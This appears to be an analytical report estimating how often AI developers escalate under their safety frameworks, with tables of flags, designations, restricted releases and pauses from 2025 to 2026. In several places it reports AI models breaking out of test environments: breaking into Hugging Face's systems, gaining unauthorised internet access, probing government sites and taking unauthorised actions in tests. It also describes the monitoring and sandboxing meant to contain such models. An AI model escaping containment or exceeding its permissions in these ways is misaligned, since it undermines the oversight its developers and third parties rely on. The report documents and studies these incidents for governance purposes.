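# How often do AI labs escalate over dangerous capabilities? Estimating rates from few and inconsistent public records

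## What is an escalation under an AI safety framework?

An AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI company states which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and what it will do if a model has one. The most common are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the company has said it will need stronger safeguards.

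An escalation is any recorded step a developer takes to heighten its response to a concern about dangerous capabilities. It can be anything from a short notice that a model might be close to a threshold to a halt in training that sets the company back by weeks. Asking how often AI companies escalate therefore makes sense only if the person asking specifies which step they mean.

### Where the frameworks came from

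The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was called ARC Evals when it published the proposal in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* listed five things a good policy should contain: limits (which test results would suggest that going further is unsafe), the protections the developer relies on, how it will evaluate models to catch early warnings, how it will respond, and how others can hold it to account. If capabilities outran protections, the developer should be prepared to stop improving its models until the protections caught up.

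METR hoped the policies would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought such worries were premature, since a company with accurate tests would halt when they showed danger and otherwise continue. METR also saw the policies as practice for later regulation, not a replacement for it. It worried that, because the science of evaluation was new, the tests might constantly raise false alarms, which matters for anyone counting escalations.

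Anthropic published the first such policy on September 19, 2023, a week before METR's post. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish such protocols, and four more have joined since. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) lists only twelve published frameworks as of December 2025: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

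Fewer than twelve companies could produce a given kind of escalation. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, and a company without a threshold can hardly announce that a model has crossed one. Nine frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development, but the two groups only partly overlap. Amazon and xAI, for instance, had described when they would halt deployment but not when they would halt development.

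The frameworks began as voluntary promises and now have some legal backing. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but lets them set the thresholds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), by researchers at the AI governance think tank GovAI, describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for that law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

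### One model through the process

Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good example because the company published something at nearly every stage. OpenAI was working under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it has since said it will revise.

The process starts before deployment, when OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that the scores reflect what a determined attacker could get out of it. If the automated results leave doubt, OpenAI can order what it calls deep dives, which can be probing by human experts, laboratory studies, or tests by outside organisations.

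Each kind of risk has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, while one at the Critical threshold creates a kind of danger with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a Critical model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. OpenAI presented this early warning as preliminary.

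Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes this stage more formally. It sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical capability level, so that staff learn of the danger before a model reaches that level between full assessments.

Internal review comes next. At OpenAI, staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for more evidence. OpenAI ran Astra on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into attacks, where it scored 100%. Worried that the answers had leaked into Astra's training data, OpenAI then built a new version from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did well on that too, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. On September 1, twenty-five days after the warning,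 OpenAI made the designation, writing in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

A designation obliges OpenAI to show that its safeguards are good enough. A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists how severe harm could occur, the protection against each path to harm, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. At the High level, the safeguards must be in place before release. At the Critical level, they must also cover development, because a model that can break into computer systems is a hazard inside the company too. OpenAI put Astra behind stricter isolation, monitored its reasoning and actions, and trained it to refuse more requests. In tests with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

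A pause, if there is one, has no fixed place in this sequence, and for Astra it came before the designation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week stop in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and a larger run still on hold. The company restarted the larger run ten days later. OpenAI cited both the early results for Astra and a security incident as reasons for the pause. In that incident, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

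The release decision comes last. On September 3 OpenAI released the model broadly as GPT-6 Astra and summarised the safeguards in *Safety overview* (2026). A small group of testers was to get the model's most advanced cybersecurity uses first.

### Who decides, and what outsiders see

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. The board may reverse the decision.

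The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. But the board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that competitors' models already pose.

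In its framework, Google DeepMind assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without identifying who must approve a release. The company describes legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for passing problems upward.

Outsiders normally see only the framework and whatever the company publishes when it releases a model, usually in a document called a system card. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each tracked risk and its reasons for releasing the model, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. The committee's deliberations are kept internal, although employees can ask for a summary. Anthropic goes further on paper, committing to a Risk Report every three to six months and a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly more risk of certain kinds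 than the models it has already analysed in public. Google DeepMind's promise is narrower. It aims to tell the relevant government authorities, but not necessarily the public, if a model reaches a critical level and poses a material risk to public safety that the company has not dealt with.

The middle of the process is mostly hidden from the public. A warning that staff investigate and dismiss, or a one-week delay to a training run, may never appear in any public record.

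### Five kinds of escalation

Astra's path contains five distinct events, and it helps to have fixed names for them.

A **flag** is a statement that a model has set off an early warning, or that the developer cannot rule out that it has reached a threshold. A **designation** is a decision to treat the model as having reached the threshold. The two are easy to confuse because companies can use the same words for both. In August 2026, OpenAI used "cannot rule out" for a warning that it then investigated, which was a flag. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it maintains to satisfy regulators, says the company has treated models as having reached a threshold because it could not rule this out, without direct evidence that they had. Those were precautionary designations. The difference is in what the company decided, which sometimes only a close reading will reveal.

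**Added safeguards** are new protections that a developer attributes to a capability concern, such as closer monitoring or tighter security. A **restricted release** limits who can use a model or some of its functions, or withholds the model from the public. A **pause** is a stop or delay in training, testing, internal use or release that the developer attributes to safety or security.

These events don't always happen in sequence, so we can't assume that each is rarer than the one before. Google DeepMind's staff may respond to an alert by concluding that the model is still far from the critical level and moving the alert threshold, which produces a flag but no further escalation. A designation may not lead to added safeguards, since OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse protections it built for earlier models. A lab may need months of security work for the first model over a threshold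 but almost none for the fifth. A lab can also pause after a security incident without having made a designation.

### Rates, and what they need

An office lift that has broken down four times in two years can illustrate four statistical terms used throughout this report. The **rate** is the number of events divided by the opportunity for them to happen, here two breakdowns a year. The **exposure** is that opportunity, measured here as two years of operation, or as the number of trips if the owner cares more about wear than age.

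Breakdowns come irregularly, so a lift with a different underlying rate could have had the same record by chance. An **interval** is the range of rates compatible with the record at a stated level. If breakdowns strike independently and at a steady rate, the 95% interval for this lift runs from about half a breakdown a year to about five. That is a wide range, and some of the counts in AI safety are smaller than four. A **prior** is a probability distribution that describes what someone believed about the rate before looking at the record. An engineer who knows that lifts of this make usually fail about once a year would combine that with the four breakdowns and estimate a rate between one and two a year.

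When estimating rates for AI companies, the hard part is often the exposure, because it differs for each kind of escalation. A hypothetical developer might release ten models in two years and assess each for three kinds of risk.

| Escalation | Count | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 6 | 30 assessments | 1 in 5 |
| Designation | 3 | 30 assessments | 1 in 10 |
| Added safeguards | 1 | 3 designations | 1 in 3 |
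| Restricted release | 1 | 10 releases | 1 in 10 |
| Pause | 1 | 24 months | 1 every two years |

A combined figure such as "twelve escalations in ten releases" would be close to useless. It would mix warnings with shutdowns, and if one model was behind five of the twelve, as Astra could have been, it would count the same episode five times. Measures of exposure other than releases are also defensible. For example, one could divide pauses by training runs if any company published how many it starts.

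### Who would use an escalation rate

Forecasters are the most obvious users. To predict whether any major developer will announce a safety pause next year, for example, they need the number of pauses per company per year. They can't substitute the rate of designations, even if it is well documented.

Measuring whether frameworks ever make a company do something it would rather not requires counting only the cases in which a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Three years without a pause could mean that a company ignored its own rules, that it always finished the safeguards in time, or that no model came close to a threshold. Under METR's original proposal, a company that keeps its protections ahead of its models never has to stop, so a count of zero pauses isn't damning in itself. Anthropic's commitment has also changed over time. According to GovAI, its first policy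 committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. In the 2026 version, the firm commitments to delay depend on what competitors are doing, and in other cases the company says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

Legislators and regulators must decide at what stage companies should have to report. If nearly every flag comes to nothing, a law that requires companies to report each one will overwhelm the agency with false alarms, and may lead companies to make their alerts less sensitive. If the duty begins only at designation, officials will hear about a model like Astra weeks after its developer first had grounds for concern. To choose sensibly between these options, they need an estimate of how many flags there are and what share of them lead to designations.

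## What do the public records show?

The table below has twenty entries, running from May 2025 to the end of November 2026. OpenAI has eleven, Anthropic seven and Google two. Nine of the twenty fall between July and September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both dealing with models that had broken into outside systems during tests.

Each row is one decision, or several that a company announced together. The table includes a designation only the first time a company used that level in that domain. OpenAI and Anthropic have since routinely treated many newer models the same way, and listing them all would make the decisions that changed something hard to find. The table also omits predictions about models that did not exist yet.

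The rows up to April 2026 come from the companies' own model cards, system cards and posts about their models. OpenAI's posts on Astra cover most of the summer, and journalists fill in much of the rest. Fortune (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describe Anthropic's summer pause, and a timeline in The Next Web covers the release of Claude Fable 5. The newsletter thezvi discusses a smaller pause at OpenAI in July. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the start date of OpenAI's September pause, and Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the end. Anthropic's November entries come from a securities filing, Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training,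 urges AI guardrails* (2026).

| Date | Developer and model | Domain | Kind | Stated reason | Action | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Designation (precautionary), added safeguards | Could not rule out threshold | Misuse filters, tighter security | Open-ended | Anthropic |
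| June 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber | Flag | Passed alert threshold | More testing, faster work on safeguards | Open-ended | Google |
| July 11, 2025 | OpenAI, open-weight model | "High-risk areas" | Pause (release) | More safety tests needed | Postponed release | About 3 weeks | OpenAI |
| July 17, 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Biology, chemistry | Designation (precautionary), added safeguards | Could not exclude High | High-level safeguards | Open-ended | OpenAI |
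| August 1, 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN | Flag | Passed alert threshold | Further testing, safeguards | Open-ended | Google |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber | Designation (precautionary), added safeguards | Could not exclude High | High-level safeguards | Open-ended | OpenAI |
| April 7, 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber | Restricted release | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Access for selected organisations only | No public release of this version | Anthropic |
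| June 9, 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | Cyber, biology, chemistry | Restricted release | High-risk uses | Blocked some requests | Open-ended | The Next Web |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, internal model | Unauthorised behaviour | Pause (internal use) | New safeguards needed | Suspended an internal deployment | Unknown | thezvi |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, frontier models in research | Security | Pause (internal use) | Hugging Face incident | Stopped runs with code execution or internet tools | Varied by workload | OpenAI |
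| July–August 2026 | OpenAI, models meant for deployment | Security, alignment | Pause (training) | Incident and Astra's early results | Stopped reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | OpenAI |
| Until August 28, 2026 | OpenAI, future versions of Astra | Security, alignment | Pause (training) | As above | Held back largest training run | At least 10 days | OpenAI |
| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cyber | Flag, added safeguards, pause (internal use) | Could not rule out Critical | Monitoring; stopped work below new security standard | Weeks, varied by workload | OpenAI |
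| Summer 2026 | Anthropic, unreleased models | Security | Pause (training) | Two incidents | Stopped some training, moved staff | "Several weeks" | Fortune, Axios |
| September 1, 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cyber | Designation, added safeguards | Met Critical threshold | Critical-level safeguards | Open-ended | OpenAI |
| September 3, 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Cyber | Restricted release | Risk of misuse | Advanced cyber uses for testers first | Open-ended | OpenAI |
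| September 20, 2026 | OpenAI, most capable models | Security | Pause (training) | Model gained internet access | Stopped training | 11 days from the incident | TechSpot, Reuters |
| November 10, 2026 | Anthropic | AI research | Designation | Expected progress | Declared threshold met | Open-ended | Anthropic |
| November 30, 2026 | Anthropic, next frontier model | Security, alignment | Pause (training) | "Higher standard of safety" | Delayed pretraining to January | At least 6 weeks | Ortutay |
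| November 30, 2026 | Anthropic, future frontier models | AI research | Added safeguards | Limit on self-improvement | Wait before use in capability research | 14 days per model | Lotz |

### The first flags and designations

Google's two entries are both flags without a designation. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed Google DeepMind's alert threshold in tests of the skills needed for cyberattacks. In a technical report published that June, Google said the model had not reached the critical level but warned that a successor might reach it soon. Google said it would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

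The second flag was for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons longer before it answers. This time the concern was CBRN weapons. According to Google's model card, Deep Think had enough technical knowledge to help with some stages of building such a weapon but did not help consistently with the hardest ones. Google released both flagged models.

Anthropic made its first designation on the day it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic had released every earlier Claude model under ASL-2 or below. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make or obtain a CBRN weapon. Anthropic had ruled out this capability for each previous model but could not do so for Opus 4, though it didn't conclude that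 Opus 4 had it. In one trial, volunteers drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those using Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet.

Anthropic then turned on two sets of protections. Filters screened conversations for a narrow class of weapons questions, and more than 100 security controls made it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic announced the protections and the model on the same day, so the announcement does not show whether it had delayed the model's release to finish them.

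OpenAI gave more notice. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it outlined stronger safeguards, wider testing, work with outside experts and extra security controls. In July, it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. OpenAI treated the system as High in biology even though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned similarly in February 2026 about GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since then. For GPT-5.6, for example, it added detectors that look for signs of abuse in the model's internal activity.

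All of these first designations were precautions. They are good evidence of what the companies do when their tests can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, but much weaker evidence that the models had that capability.

The 2025 entries also include one pause made without a flag or designation. On July 11, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's open-weight model, whose weights anyone would be able to download. He said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and noted that it could not take the weights back after release. OpenAI released the model on August 5. It had meanwhile trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and reported that even this version did not reach High.

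### Restricted releases in spring 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology and security companies, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool.

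This release was the most restricted in the table, but Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction, and the policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks. A count of only the steps that a framework required would therefore omit one of the clearest examples of a company withholding a model because of what it could do.

Two months later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which The Next Web describes as a version of Mythos with guardrails that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. With this release, Anthropic moved from limiting who could use the model to limiting what people could do with it.

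### Astra, from July to September 2026

The events around Astra began with other OpenAI models, which broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on any task that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item. Some resumed under the new controls and some needed further changes, so this pause has no single end date.

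Also in July, OpenAI suspended internal use of a model while it built new safeguards. thezvi praised the company for pausing and for describing the pause in detail, but argued that better controls would not fix a model's tendency to get around its instructions whenever they interfere with a task.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, including some of Astra's training. Staff used the time to attack and harden their own research environments and to extend their monitoring. OpenAI says the pause came after the Hugging Face incident but doesn't give exact dates, and press accounts disagree on whether it happened in July or August.

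On the evening of August 6, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It told the public the next day, which is the shortest documented gap between decision and announcement for any flag in the table. OpenAI escalated in three ways at once. It flagged the model, began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, and stopped any internal activity with it that did not yet meet a stricter security standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called the "cannot rule out" statement a designation, more than three weeks before OpenAI made one.

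In its August 18 post, OpenAI disclosed the reinforcement-learning pause and estimated that monitoring, one of its new precautions, used extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing it monitored. The post also said that staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. OpenAI could therefore be pausing individual runs fairly often without any of those pauses appearing in the public record.

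At that point, a significant number of training and evaluation jobs involving Astra were still on hold until more secure environments were available. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run, which was for future versions of the model, was also still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28 but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

The Critical designation came four days after the restart. Besides the benchmark results, OpenAI relied on expert-led tests in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Unlike the precautionary designations of 2025 and February 2026, this one was based on demonstrated capability.

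OpenAI also had to argue that its safeguards were sufficient. In one test, it recreated the situation behind the Hugging Face incident by giving models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, tried to attack the forbidden targets in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. That is encouraging, though OpenAI designed the test and ran it in a simulated environment.

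OpenAI released Astra two days after the designation. It planned to give defenders access to the model's advanced cybersecurity uses after the first testers, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The sequence matters to anyone who treats designation as the point when a framework starts to constrain a lab, because OpenAI had taken the disruptive steps earlier, after the incident and the flag. By September 1, the two-week pause had ended, the large run had resumed, and OpenAI already considered the safeguards good enough for release.

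### Anthropic's pause in the summer

In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for "several weeks", as Fortune reported. If the pause lasted that long, it may already have been under way when Anthropic stated its position in mid-August.

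Two incidents reported in late July prompted it. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. In both incidents, the models were running without their normal cyber safeguards, as the tests required.

This pause affected more than the training schedule. Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios, and gave its pretraining researchers safeguard and security work. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job, so the disruption had no fixed end date.

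### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after one of its research models gained limited internet access from an environment that should have prevented it. TechSpot dates the incident to September 20, and Reuters reports that training resumed eleven days later, on October 1.

The pause's exact length depends on when OpenAI decided to stop. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to September 25, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites. If that is right, the pause lasted six days and may have had a different trigger. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, and that it expected to need to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

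To check whether the condition was met, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. It described the result in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which it published on October 23, more than three weeks after training had resumed.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well the repairs worked. A day before that post, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every one that affected its production safeguards. According to Reuters, the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

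### Anthropic in November

The first escalation in November concerned the automation of AI research. On November 5, METR published an estimate based on Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews. Ortutay reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR's researchers believed much of the acceleration came from AI itself.

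On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on the progress it expected rather than on what it had observed in its current models. Unlike any other designation in the table, this was a judgement about where the company as a whole was heading. Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, by comparison, were finished systems whose abilities were in doubt. The designation doesn't fit easily into a rate per model because no single model reached the threshold.

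Twenty days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text and other data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic also took more than 100 technical employees off advancing its models and moved many of them to alignment work.

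Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. He called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said the delay would grow if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January, so six weeks is a minimum. Investors did not seem to mind. Ortutay notes that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% that day.

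Amodei himself probably wouldn't call this a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing down instead. The delay counts here because Anthropic put off a stage of training and gave safety and security as the reason. The delay also went further than the company was willing to go in June, when, according to The Next Web, it called for a coordinated slowdown among the leading developers but stopped short of pausing on its own.

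At the same time, Anthropic announced a standing rule that after training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Lotz describes the rule as experimental, and Amodei presented it as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. If Anthropic follows the rule, it will delay one kind of internal use by two weeks for every such model. Counting each delay as a new response to danger would be misleading.

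On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass people. Its proposals are for the industry, so the table has no row for them.

Only one of the pauses, the August 7 halt to some of the work on Astra, followed from a capability threshold alone. Security incidents or unauthorised behaviour prompted most of the others, at least in part, while Anthropic's November delay had no specific trigger. The number of pauses is therefore a poor measure of whether the frameworks work as written, because a company can pause often for reasons that its thresholds do not cover.

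### When developers said a threshold was not reached

Explicit negative findings matter as much as escalations for estimating a rate, because they count toward the exposure. Without them, ten designations could have come from ten assessments or from a hundred. They are also easier to miss than escalations, since they usually take up only a few lines in a long technical document. The following examples come from the developers' own reports.

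| Date | Developer and model | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | Did not need ASL-3 safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Did not need ASL-4 safeguards |
| June 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reached no critical capability level |
| July 2025 | Amazon, Nova Premier | Below critical thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and AI research |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b (the delayed open-weight model) | Below High |
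| September 2025 | Meta, Code World Model | No frontier risks beyond those already present |
| October 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Did not need ASL-3 safeguards |
| November 2025 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Reached no critical capability level |
| 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | High, not Critical, in cybersecurity |

These findings are based on different standards. Amazon compared Nova Premier with fixed thresholds and judged it safe to release. Meta said that releasing its Code World Model, a system for programming research, would not add to the dangers that existing AI already posed. A quite dangerous model could pass Meta's test if existing models were just as dangerous.

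Some models also appear as both an escalation and a negative finding. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an alert without reaching the critical level. Opus 4 needed ASL-3 but not ASL-4, and OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High but not Critical. A count has to specify the level as well as the model, because the same assessment could otherwise be recorded as either an escalation or a negative finding.

### Late and missing documents

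Some models had no published findings on dangerous capabilities when they were released. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 and published a model card on August 20, six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and published no system card, saying the model was not at the frontier.

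Google and xAI eventually supplied their documents, so a count made at the end of 2025 would include models that were missing from one made on the day of release. GPT-4.1 is a harder case because its developer decided whether it needed a report at all. If companies leave out the models they consider less capable, the share of reported models that reach a threshold will be higher than the share of all models that do.

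Neither table has an entry from Microsoft, which has published a framework, or from any Chinese developer. The Chinese company Zhipu AI made the Seoul commitments, but METR's list of published frameworks includes no company from China. The closest thing to a Chinese record is a risk analysis published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that also builds models. The laboratory tested recent models from several countries against two sets of limits, "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk. Some models crossed yellow lines, but none crossed a red one. Because the laboratory was mostly judging other developers' models, its warnings do not show what those developers would have decided themselves.

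### Delays for other reasons

AI companies also postpone models that aren't good enough or that they have too few chips to run. From outside, these delays can look like safety pauses, so the main table includes only delays that the developer attributed to safety or security.

In April 2025 Altman delayed GPT-5 by a few months, saying that OpenAI had found it harder than expected to combine the model's features and wanted enough computing capacity to meet demand. In May the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. In August the *Financial Times* reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had postponed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. The last two explanations are less certain because they came from people speaking to reporters, not from company announcements.

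OpenAI postponed the release of its open-weight model twice, for different reasons. In June 2025, Altman moved it to later in the summer, saying that the research team had done something unexpected that would be worth the wait. In July, OpenAI postponed it again for safety tests.

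## Why do careful readers count different numbers?

Two people could read every document behind the twenty entries above and count different numbers of escalations without either making a mistake. They first have to decide which events are similar enough to count together and which account of each event to believe. To turn the total into a rate, they also have to choose what to divide it by. Statistical analysis can't fix these choices afterwards because it starts from the resulting numbers.

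### Thresholds with similar names

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both call a level of cybersecurity danger "critical", but they define it differently. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

Google DeepMind instead looks at how much a model helps attackers, compared with a world without generative AI. A model reaches the critical level if it makes high-impact attacks easier by enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. It could do that by speeding up skilled criminals, even if it could never run an attack alone. Google's critical level therefore seems closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical. Anyone counting across companies should match thresholds by the capability they require, not by label.

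The phrase "cannot rule out", which OpenAI used in its early warning about Astra, causes similar trouble. Google DeepMind uses the same phrase to define one of its levels, for models that are good at understanding their own situation and avoiding oversight. A model reaches that level when Google DeepMind cannot rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. The same wording that counted as a flag for Astra would therefore count as a designation at Google DeepMind.

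Designations also differ in the evidence behind them. Of the five in the main table, one followed demonstrated capability (Astra), three were precautions (Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex), and one was based on expected progress (Anthropic's designation for AI research). A reader who accepts only demonstrated capability would count one designation. Including the precautions makes four, and including the one based on expected progress makes five.

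Designations based on forecasts are especially hard to compare across companies. Anthropic could act because it expects AI to accelerate AI development, while Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent threshold applies only once AI "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Even if both companies had the same internal data and the same forecast, Anthropic might announce a designation and Google might not. A good count therefore gives separate totals for designations based on demonstrated capability, on a failure to rule that capability out, and on a forecast.

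### Three definitions of a capability-driven pause

The number of pauses depends even more on the definition used. Three announcements from 2026 serve as examples. OpenAI made one in August about Astra and its training runs. Anthropic made the other two, one about its summer pause, which the press reported in September, and one in November about pretraining. Each row of the table below adds a condition to the row above it.

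| What counts | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, September | Anthropic, November | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer stopped or delayed work for safety or security | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| It also pointed to something specific its models had done or scored | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| It also gave a framework threshold as the trigger | Yes | No | No | 1 |

The November case no longer counts at the second row. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a paragraph from the essay in which Amodei attributes the delay to a higher standard for the next generation of models and mentions neither a test result nor a threshold. The September case no longer counts at the third row. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) linked the company's pauses to models that had gained access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic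 told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test environments. Those incidents involved capable models, but Anthropic did not say that a model had crossed a threshold.

OpenAI's "yes" in the third row depends on its halt to some Astra work on August 7. Its better-known pause that month, when it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks, qualifies less clearly because OpenAI later tied it to the Hugging Face incident. A reader who thinks of those two weeks as "the August pause" could reasonably count zero cases under the strictest definition.

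The table does not include OpenAI's further pause in late September, which would add one to each of the first two totals and leave the third unchanged.

The strictest definition suits someone asking whether frameworks constrain companies, while the broadest is better for forecasting whether a company will stop work for any safety reason. Neither is the correct definition of a pause in general, but "capability-driven" should probably refer to the third definition.

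Readers also differ on what counts as a single pause. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's November essay on two other delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, and had limited the internal use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Readers could therefore count one announcement or three pauses.

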